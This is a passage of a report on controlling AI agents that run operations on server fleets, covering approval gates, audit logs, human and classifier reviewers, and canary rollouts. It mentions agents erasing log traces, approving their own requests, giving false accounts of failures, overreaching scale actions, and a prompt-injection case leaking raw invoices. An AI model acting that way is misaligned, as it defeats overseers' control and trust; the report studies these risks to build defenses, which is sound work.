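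The agent should be able only to read the data it needs and submit a proposal. The executor runs on a separate machine under a separate account and accepts only signed records. If the agent wrongly reports that Lindqvist has agreed, the executor does nothing, because the agent can't produce Lindqvist's signature. This works only if the signing key is out of the agent's reach. An agent that controls the approver's browser while the approver is signed in may be able to press the approval button itself, which is a reason to keep the key on a physical device that requires a touch.

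The gate should also reject any host list that includes a machine that runs the gate, the executor or the log. Approved scripts often run as root, and a root script on the executor's machine could read the credentials for the whole fleet.

The log needs similar protection, since an agent that can edit it can remove traces of its own mistakes, either deliberately or while deleting old files to free disk space. The executor should write the entries, and the agent should have at most read access. Under NIST's control on separation of duties, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, people who administer access rights should likewise not administer the audit functions. An older version of another NIST control, quoted in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve the deletion or movement of any audit information the organisation selects.

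If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry breaks the link to the later ones. A person with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the organisation should regularly store the latest hash elsewhere, under a different administrator.

A complete log can still contain a false rationale. In the example, the agent probably wrote both the script and the reason for running it, so if it misread the disk measurements, both contain the same error. The approver will see that they agree, but that is little evidence that either is correct. The gate should therefore take the measurements directly from the monitoring system and compare them with the claim for each of the 2,000 hosts. An approver can also check some hosts by hand, but this reliably finds only widespread errors. If 5% of the hosts don't belong on the list, a random sample of 10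 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. If only one host is wrong, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it.

### What NIST's controls require

NIST's main control on changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, applies to the types of change an organisation chooses to control. The organisation must review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, and document the decision. It must also keep records of the changes for a period it chooses. A supplementary control requires software that blocks a change until it has the necessary approvals, but only NIST's "high" baselines, meant for the most critical systems, include it. For other systems, a form and a rule that staff are supposed to obey can in principle satisfy the main control.

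A stricter option is dual authorization for changes. NIST requires two "qualified individuals" to approve and implement the change, with the expertise to judge whether it correctly implements what was approved. The executor can handle the mechanical part of this check by comparing hashes, which confirms that two scripts are identical more reliably than a person can. It can't determine whether the script achieves the purpose stated in the rationale.

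NIST presents two-person approval mainly as a protection against insiders, and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always approve each other's work. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. Another control provides an emergency override, which defined roles may use under defined conditions and which leaves an audit trail.

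These controls let the organisation decide which commands need two people, and they don't require a fixed host list or a hash for the approval. A company could plausibly satisfy them with a record that approves "disk clean-up on production servers".

### Approval in existing products

Multi Admin Approval, the Intune feature that would have been relevant to the Stryker attack, has several of the properties described above. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, an organisation can switch it on for device wipes, scripts on Windows devices, changes to administrators' roles and other types of change. Nobody, not even a Global Administrator, can approve their own request. The requester writes a business justification and, if the approver accepts the request, must return and select "Complete" before Intune makes the change. A request expires if nobody processes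 it further within three days. Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so an administrator in a hurry has to contact the approvers another way.

The justification is free text, and Microsoft describes no step that checks it against data and none that freezes the membership of a device group. An approver who accepts the assignment of a script to "all finance laptops" may therefore be approving it for whichever devices are in the group when the script runs, rather than for a fixed list.

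The approval rule for roles addresses the weakness that the Stryker attackers may have exploited when they created a new administrator. But it can also prevent an organisation from setting up approvals, because the setup requires role changes that themselves need approval. Microsoft's workaround is to delete the rule, make the changes and recreate the rule. While the rule is deleted, role changes don't need a second person's approval, so it would be sensible to have a colleague watch.

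Configuration Manager has a narrower kind of approval. It has separate permissions for writing, approving and running scripts, and by default authors can't approve their own. The approval command, documented in Microsoft's *Approve-CMScript*, takes the script's identifier and an optional comment. The hosts and parameters appear only in the command that runs the script, documented in Microsoft's *Invoke-CMScript*, so the approval doesn't cover them. Someone with permission to run scripts can use an approved one on a single laptop and later on a collection of thousands, with different parameters, without new approval.

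The protection is also easy to weaken. One of Microsoft's examples illustrates the command with a few lines of code that approve every waiting script the current user didn't write. Anyone who copies it approves scripts without opening them. Desai's guide explains how administrators who find the approval button greyed out can turn off the ban on approving their own scripts.

GRR is an open-source tool from Google that investigators use to collect evidence from many machines. Users can look up basic information about a machine freely, but they need a colleague's approval to browse its files or start a task on it, according to GRR's *Approval-based workflow*. To start a "hunt", which runs a task across many machines, they need an administrator's approval. Every request must include a reason, which GRR keeps displaying in a corner of the screen while the user works on the machine. Other tools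 could copy this simple reminder. An approval for a machine appears to cover whatever the user does there, so it resembles temporary access, whereas an approval for a hunt is closer to approval for an operation. GRR makes no access checks by default, so an organisation has to switch on the approval system. GRR also offers a separate, limited form of access for automated programs, which would suit an AI agent better than a person's account would.

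With some products, a person approves a whole session. Trend Micro, another security company, lets customers require approval before an analyst opens a remote shell, which then remains available for a period the organisation chooses. The approver sees none of the commands in advance. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, ties the approval to a single request. According to HashiCorp's *Manage access to Vault with joint controller authorization*, the requester receives a token that releases the secret only once everyone required has approved. But Vault then gives the requester the secret itself, and if that is a server's root password, the requester can use it to run any command. It is therefore safer to give the password to an executor.

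Frameworks for building AI agents often have an approval step too. Typically, the framework pauses when the model requests a tool, displays the tool's name and exact arguments, and continues if the user agrees. This ties the approval to one command more closely than Configuration Manager does. However, if the argument is a label such as "production", the user is approving a query that has not yet been resolved to specific machines. The user is also usually the person who gave the agent its task, so one person both assigns and approves the work, and many frameworks let that person allow a type of command for the rest of the session. The approval check often runs in the same program as the agent, where the agent can reach the credentials. A developer can avoid this by giving the agent a tool that only submits proposals to the gate.

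## How often human approvers catch a bad action

The executor runs any script Lindqvist signs, even a wrong one, so the value of an approval depends on how often approvers notice faults. Researchers have begun to measure this, though mostly with people supervising an AI agent on a single computer.

### Anthropic's experiment

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual subscribers and teams. In this mode a classifier, a second AI model, decides whether a command may run. Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

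A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

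The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The full breakdown follows from these figures:

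| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed to pass both the classifier and the tester, 110 would have run, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a second check helps less than the two separate catch rates would suggest.

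Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, although an outside vendor collected the human decisions. The testers had little to lose, whereas a server administrator who reads a command that could erase the company's own database has more reason to be careful and knows more about what belongs on that server. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, while the wrong identifiers in Atlassian's deletion request looked just like the right ones.

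The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

Records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans.

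Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure".

### What a better approval screen can do

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed this recipient and this tool, and only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

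The same thing could happen on a fleet. An agent might add the label "web" to 500 database servers while tidying the inventory, and an hour later propose cleaning up all servers with that label. Each step would look reasonable to someone who saw only that step.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960. The first screen showed only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around a summary of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

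| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With consequence summary | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. The further gain from the summary is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the summary, compared with 39 of 120 with the information alone. Each set of 120 decisions came from only 20 people, so two or three careless participants could account for the difference. After adjusting for such effects, the researchers estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of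 3.8. The summary may have made no difference, or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

Compared with the short description, the summary screen doubled the time per decision and raised the number of refused legitimate requests from 10 to 17 out of 120. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the summary screen was no better than the log, and users of each approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

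Even with the short description, participants caught 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the requests in this study were harmful, so participants soon learned to expect them. An approver who has seen 300 good proposals in a row expects the next one to be good too.

### Why people approve harmful requests

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products on the market in April 2026 asked for approval while the agent was working. A single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts. The developer has to stop work to answer each one, and nearly always approves.

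In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 about how they deal with approval prompts. Of the survey respondents, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people don't always notice this in themselves or like to admit it. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing.

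Still, about 77% of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is somewhat encouraging for fleet operations, which often involve these actions. But approvers come to expect a recurring request such as a monthly disk clean-up, and it will look the same in a month when the script is wrong.

Many people eventually turn the prompts off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or that had flaws which could lead to this. In 105 of them, the user's role in reviewing actions contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. People are more likely to report failures than uneventful sessions, so these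 counts don't measure how often automatic approval goes wrong. But the reports do show that frequent prompts can lead users to turn off human review entirely.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a more attentive user wouldn't have had enough information to judge it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in setup.py to run.

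People can also review actively and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked a proposal properly.

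The only direct comparison here doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 60% of these seven. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and participants decided on the other ten, blocking 54% of the seven.

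The session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop, and removing eight prompts couldn't relieve much of it. The result is still a reason not to assume that an approver who receives half as many requests will examine each one twice as well. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

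### Classifiers as reviewers

A classifier doesn't tire as a human approver does, but it has other weaknesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A fast filter flags suspicious commands, and the model then reasons about those at greater length.

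On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, this version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It found something that looked like consent without checking "whether it's consent for the blast radius of the action". In the standard example, a classifier of this type might treat Osei's instruction to "clean up the disks" as permission for any deletion on any number of servers.

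One of Anthropic's internal examples resembles a fleet operation. Late in a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster of servers runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The example shows that agents attempt actions on that scale and that a classifier can stop one, but Anthropic chose the example and doesn't say how many similar commands the classifier let through.

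Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence from real work supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, and another AI model graded the harm.

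Hiding the agent's surroundings from the classifier protects it from manipulation but also limits what it can judge. If an agent looks up a job and then asks to cancel it, the classifier can't determine whether the job's identifier came from the lookup or the agent made it up. Similarly, a classifier given a good clean-up script and a list of 2,000 host identifiers couldn't detect that 500 of them belong to databases. An ordinary program can find this out in seconds by looking up each identifier in the inventory.

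Giving an AI reviewer more to read can make it raise more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models that reviewed other models' work. When the reviewers also received a detailed account of how the work was done, they missed 0% of the flawed work instead of 1.4%, but raised false alarms about 60% of the correct work instead of 39%. At that rate, people would soon ignore the alarms. The false alarms fell by up to 32 percentage points when the account linked each piece of evidence to the option it concerned, which suggests giving the reviewer specific facts without the agent's story about them.

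Wang and colleagues object to relying on AI reviewers because text that manipulates the agent may manipulate the reviewer too, and because only the user knows what the user wants. Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute the second point, since its commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. For example, Osei may be the only one who knows that one department's servers are being audited and must keep their temporary files. Osei is more likely to use that knowledge if a program has already counted the hosts and rejected the obvious mistakes.

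### From single commands to whole operations

Lindqvist receives one request for the whole disk clean-up rather than dozens of prompts in the middle of other work. This is more like reviewing a plan than answering a command prompt, so the 39% rejection rate for plans looks encouraging.

The 39% figure doesn't show how often users catch a dangerous plan, because they may also reject a plan that is too elaborate, prefer another design or change their mind. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the plans contained a dangerous step or how many of those the users rejected, so users could have approved every dangerous plan.

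The comparison also fails in two respects. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. Atlassian's plan was fine, for example, but its identifiers were wrong. The person who reviews a plan in Claude Code has also usually asked for it and knows what it should achieve, while an independent second approver may be hearing about the task for the first time.

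No published study seems to have measured how often approvers catch a bad operation on a fleet, but existing rates can give a rough idea of how many would get through. Suppose an organisation's agents submit 1,000 proposals a year, 10 of them harmful. If approvers catch 13.6% of those, as in Anthropic's experiment, eight or nine get approved. If they catch 75.8%, as with the consequence summary in the study by Hossain and colleagues, two or three get approved.

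These two results don't show that a better screen would save six operations, because the rates come from different tasks and different people, and harmful requests were rare in one study but made up half of the other. Within the study by Hossain and colleagues, replacing the short description with the summary would reduce the number of harmful operations that pass from between five and six to between two and three. Both numbers would probably be higher on real proposals, of which only 1% are harmful.

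The people who used the summary screen also refused 14.2% of the legitimate requests. At that rate, the organisation's approvers would refuse about 140 of the 990 good proposals to stop seven or eight bad ones. Only one refusal in 20 would be justified, and each of the others would cause a delay and require an explanation. Approvers who notice this will become more lenient, and will then catch fewer harmful proposals.

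At the median of 33 seconds per decision, reviewing all 1,000 proposals would take about nine hours a year. That is very little for actions that can each reach thousands of machines. An organisation could spend ten minutes on each proposal, or about 167 hours a year, but nobody has tested how many faults people catch with that much time.

### Designing the approval screen

The studies don't settle what the best screen looks like, but they suggest what it should contain. For the disk clean-up, Lindqvist could see the following:

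| On the screen | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Free up space on the web servers", from R. Osei |
| Hosts | 2,000 of the 10,000 production servers; 2,000 web servers, no databases |
| Expected effect | Deletes 47 TB of files older than 14 days; restarts nothing |
| Dry run | Completed on all 2,000 hosts; median 23 GB per host, largest 41 GB; all files in /srv/app/tmp |
| Recovery | No backup of these files; deletion is permanent |
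| Automated check | No objections |

The full script and the other fields of the record should be one click away.

Lindqvist should receive one request for the whole operation, and none for measuring disk space. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends reserving prompts for consequential actions, but treats the right number as an open research question. Limiting an agent's daily proposals also helps against deliberate flooding. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

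The screen should show the number of machines after the gate has looked them up, broken down by role. If an agent relabelled 500 databases as web servers, "All servers with the label web" would look the same to Lindqvist as before, but "2,500 hosts, including 500 that became web servers today" would show the change. An approver can't read 2,000 identifiers carefully, but can easily notice that a number is too large or that a type of server doesn't belong.

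At least one of Atlassian's reviewers would very likely have objected if a screen had shown them the line "permanently deletes 883 customer sites". That line has to come from a program that checks what each identifier refers to, because an agent's own account may be false. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account of what had happened.

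In a dry run, the script lists the files it would delete on each host without deleting them. Suppose three of the 2,000 hosts lack the setting the script uses to build its path, so it would delete everything on their disks. If that means 400 GB per host, the average deletion across all 2,000 hosts rises by only about 0.6 GB, which approvers won't notice. The approval screen should therefore show the largest per-host totals and any folder that appears on only a few hosts.

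A dry run is only as accurate as the code that produces it, and some actions, such as restarting a service, have no useful preview. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets a command actually run but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the held-back changes noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. The file system gives a more accurate preview than a dry run, but it covers only changes to files, and an organisation would need to install it on every host.

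**Automated checks before human review.** Before Lindqvist sees a proposal, the gate should check the rationale against the monitoring data, compare the host list with the inventory, and run a classifier on the script. It can then return obviously bad proposals to the agent without taking up a person's attention. If a check finds a problem, the screen should show it prominently and name the hosts or lines of code concerned.

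It is less clear how the screen should report that the check found nothing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a redesigned display of the agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that a column of green checkmarks contributed. A gate could hide the "no objections" line until the approver has made a first decision, though nobody seems to have tested this on fleet operations.

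Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider what can go wrong and whether they could reverse it, and they recommend that prompts show both. If the recovery line shows that a deletion is permanent, Lindqvist has a reason to spend ten minutes on the proposal instead of one.

An organisation can use Anthropic's method to measure how often its own approvers catch bad actions. The gate occasionally submits a proposal with a known fault, such as 40 database servers in a list of web servers, and records whether the approver refuses it. The executor rejects these test proposals even if the approver accepts them, so they can't do harm. If approvers catch 12 of 20, the true rate is probably between 39% and 78%. The range is wide, but it is based on the organisation's own people, screens and servers. Knowing about the tests also gives approvers a reason to expect faults in the proposals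 they read.

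## Choosing and judging the canary hosts

Approvers, classifiers and dry runs all assess the disk clean-up before it changes anything. The script first deletes files on production servers when the executor runs it on the 20 canary hosts, which are all handling real traffic. Some of these hosts have an older operating system or a different disk controller, and an engineer may have changed a setting by hand on one of them during an outage two years ago. A reviewer can't find these differences by reading the script, and a test lab reproduces only the ones its staff know about.

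Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its workbook for engineers who run large services, argues that test environments never match production completely, so some defects will get past any set of tests. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Waze's estimate concerns new versions of software rather than scripts run on a fleet.

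The case for canaries gets stronger as AI systems write more of the changes. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that their company, CloudKitchens, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They haven't seen code quality fall, which they attribute to careful human inspection. But they expect companies to need lighter safeguards if AI-written code keeps increasing. Bilal and colleagues count canary rollout among the gates that an AI agent must not be able to bypass.

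### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows machines around the world. The incident did not involve generative AI. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). If all 8.5 million devices received the update in those 78 minutes, the average was about 109,000 devices a minute.

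CrowdStrike's program on each host, called the sensor, gets two types of update. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind. The other type, Rapid Response Content, is a set of patterns the sensor uses to recognise suspicious behavior. According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, to all customers simultaneously. The faulty update was one of them. It crashed hosts running sensor version 7.11 (released in February 2024) or later, so even if a customer had stayed a version behind, its machines could still crash.

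CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the earlier tests passed. The definition for one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and none of the four patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April 2024 used the field. One of the two new patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and reached invalid memory. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

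A separate program, the Content Validator, had checked the new patterns before release, but it wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike says it released the patterns based on a stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the four earlier patterns. None of these showed what would happen when a pattern used a specific value in the 21st field.

A canary run would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Each machine crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a common type of event, so the wait would have been short. Even if only half of the machines had crashed, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones would all survive is about one in a million. But waiting for the results would have delayed protection when the updates responded to new attacks. Google strongly advises running one canary deployment at a time. At 12 updates a day, that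 leaves at most two hours for each.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values, added a check that prevents the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and written tests that put a specific value in every field. According to InformationWeek's *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike’s Congressional Hearing?*, the company now tests Rapid Response Content internally, then releases it to early adopters and then to increasingly large groups. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or keep a host on one version of the content. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode. The company doesn't give the sizes of the groups there, or the number of faulty updates it has stopped in an early group, so it is hard to judge how well the new process works.

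Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires other security companies in its partner programme to release updates in stages and monitor the results.

### How many canaries to use

The CrowdStrike fault was easy to find because it broke nearly every host that it reached. Suppose instead that a fault breaks a share *p* of the hosts on the list, and the executor picks *n* canaries at random. Each canary escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one breaks is therefore

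P(at least one canary breaks) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of hosts the fault breaks | Hosts broken if it reaches all 2,000 | Chance that at least one of 20 canaries breaks | Canaries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 100 | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 200 | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 400 | 99% | 14 |

The last column is the smallest whole number *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. The formula treats each pick as independent, but the executor never picks the same server twice. Each healthy server it picks leaves a slightly higher share of faulty ones among the rest. With a list of 2,000 servers, it therefore needs 277 canaries instead of 299 for a fault that affects 1% of them, and 58 instead of 59 for a fault that affects 5%.

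Twenty canaries are most likely to catch the faults that would do the most damage. A fault that breaks 1% of the hosts will probably get past them, but it can break only 20 servers. Mid-sized faults are more troublesome, because one that breaks 5% of the hosts has a 36% chance of getting past the canaries and could then break 100 servers, unless someone notices it in a later wave.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 20 randomly chosen canaries all stay healthy, the organisation can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 14%, so almost 280 servers in a fleet of 2,000 could still be broken.

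Using 299 canaries would give much better evidence, but a script that breaks every host would break 299 at the first stage instead of 20. According to New Relic's *Canary deploys best practices*, the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič describes this tradeoff as part of a three-way balance between the number of canaries, the time they run and the measures used to judge them. A basic evaluation doesn't need a very large canary group to detect critical problems, according to Google's chapter, which fits the last row of the table.

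The formula also assumes that someone notices every canary that breaks. If monitoring detects only half of the failures, a fault that breaks 5% of hosts is as hard to find as one that breaks 2.5%, and the chance of finding it with 20 canaries falls from 64% to 40%.

### Which hosts to choose

The gate, not the agent, should pick the canaries from the operation's own host list. An agent may have examined a few servers while writing the script, and the script is most likely to work on those. Atlassian's run on 30 sites shows why the canaries must come from the same list as the full operation. The run succeeded, but it used an older list than the one that contained the wrong identifiers.

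A random draw can leave out rare types of host. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 servers have an older operating system on which the script deletes the wrong folder. A random group of 20 canaries has about a two in three chance of including none of them. The gate can avoid this by drawing separately from each type, for example 17 canaries from the 1,960 ordinary servers and three from the 40 older ones. If the script fails on every older server, one canary of that type is enough to reveal the problem. If it fails on half of them, three canaries have about an 88% chance of revealing it.

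This method needs a limit because types multiply. Four operating system versions, five hardware models and three data centers make 60 combinations, three times the number of canaries. The gate should therefore group hosts by whatever the operation depends on. For the clean-up, the operating system and the application that writes the temporary files matter most, but for a new disk driver, hardware would matter most. People can be wrong about what matters, though. According to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston sees staged release as a protection against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. It is therefore sensible to choose some canaries at random.

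The canaries also shouldn't include every copy of the same data or every server behind one service. If the script destroys what is on them, the remaining copies need to be on hosts that it hasn't reached yet.

Sometimes the organisation already knows which hosts are unusual. In the earlier example, three of the 2,000 servers lack the setting that the script uses to build its path. Twenty random canaries have only a 3% chance of including one of these servers, and if they did, the script would reveal the fault by erasing that server's disk. The dry run covers all 2,000 servers and can show the problem, in which case the gate should reject the proposal.

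Many organisations begin with volunteers or test machines instead, because a failure there affects fewer people. Staff who volunteer for early updates often work in IT, have newer laptops and fix small problems without telling anyone. A test server may have been installed last week and have no old temporary files, so the clean-up has nothing to delete. A fault that occurs only on old machines could affect 5% of the fleet but none of the volunteers, and adding more volunteers would not help detect it. An organisation can still try an operation on volunteers and test machines first, as CrowdStrike does with its own machines, as long as it then runs the operation on canaries from the real fleet.

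The time of the run also matters. Google points out that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the servers are lightly loaded, may miss them.

### Telling a healthy canary from a sick one

Someone has to decide before the run what counts as a failure, for the same reason that the approval record contains the stop conditions. For example, the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker combines several measures into a score, and its guide *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95. The guide also tells users to adjust such marks to their own application. They should do this between runs, not during one.

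The canaries' results mean little unless they are compared with results from untouched hosts of the same types over the same period. Suppose the clean-up starts at 10:10, and an hour later the canaries respond 20% more slowly. If traffic has grown over the morning, the untouched hosts may have slowed down just as much. Google therefore considers it risky to compare only the periods before and after a change.

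Monitoring also has to show the two groups separately. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation, while the canaries' error rate clearly shows the problem. Measuring over a period longer than the canary run can also obscure the result. If the run lasts 30 minutes and the tool counts errors over the past hour, half of that hour predates the run.

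Google built an automated service for this comparison. According to *Canary Analysis* (2018), it tests whether the canaries are "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether they are healthy in absolute terms. The comparison can fail when both groups depend on the same systems. If the canaries overload a shared database, the untouched servers slow down too, and the difference between the groups may disappear. Google's chapter therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

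The executor should check what the script did on each canary as well as its exit code, the number a script returns when it ends. Zero normally means success, but a clean-up script can return zero after deleting the wrong files, or none at all. The executor should therefore also check that free disk space has grown by about as much as the dry run predicted, that the application still answers requests, and that the files outside the temporary folder are still there.

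**Hosts that stop reporting.** A crashed machine can't send an error message. Suppose six of the 20 canaries crash and the other 14 report success. A program that counts only the reports it receives shows a 100% success rate, but the true rate is 70%. The executor should confirm that each canary is online just before the run and count it as failed if it doesn't report by a set time.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that Microsoft's crash reports from the CrowdStrike failure covered only some of the affected devices, because Microsoft samples the reports and collects them only from customers who agree to share them. CrowdStrike measured the recovery by the number of sensors online, which on 29 July, ten days after the failure, was about 99% of the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from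 week to week, so it can reveal a large failure but not a small one.

**False alarms.** Each additional measure can reveal another type of fault, but it can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose each measure has a 5% chance of crossing its limit on healthy canaries, and the measures vary independently. With 12 measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. To bring this down to 5%, the organisation would have to loosen each limit until healthy canaries cross it only about 0.4% of the time, and would then miss more real faults.

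Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, it prefers failed requests and response times to processor use, which can rise without affecting users. If false alarms are too frequent, operators start to ignore the canary process or switch it off, much as users do with approval prompts.

The clean-up stops if any canary fails, and this rule can also cause false alarms. If 1% of servers fail a health check in an ordinary hour, the chance that at least one of 20 canaries fails is 18%, even if the script is harmless. With 299 canaries, the chance is 95%, so the rule would stop nearly every operation. An engineer can investigate one failure among 20 canaries, but a group of 299 needs a rule that compares its failure rate with that of untouched hosts.

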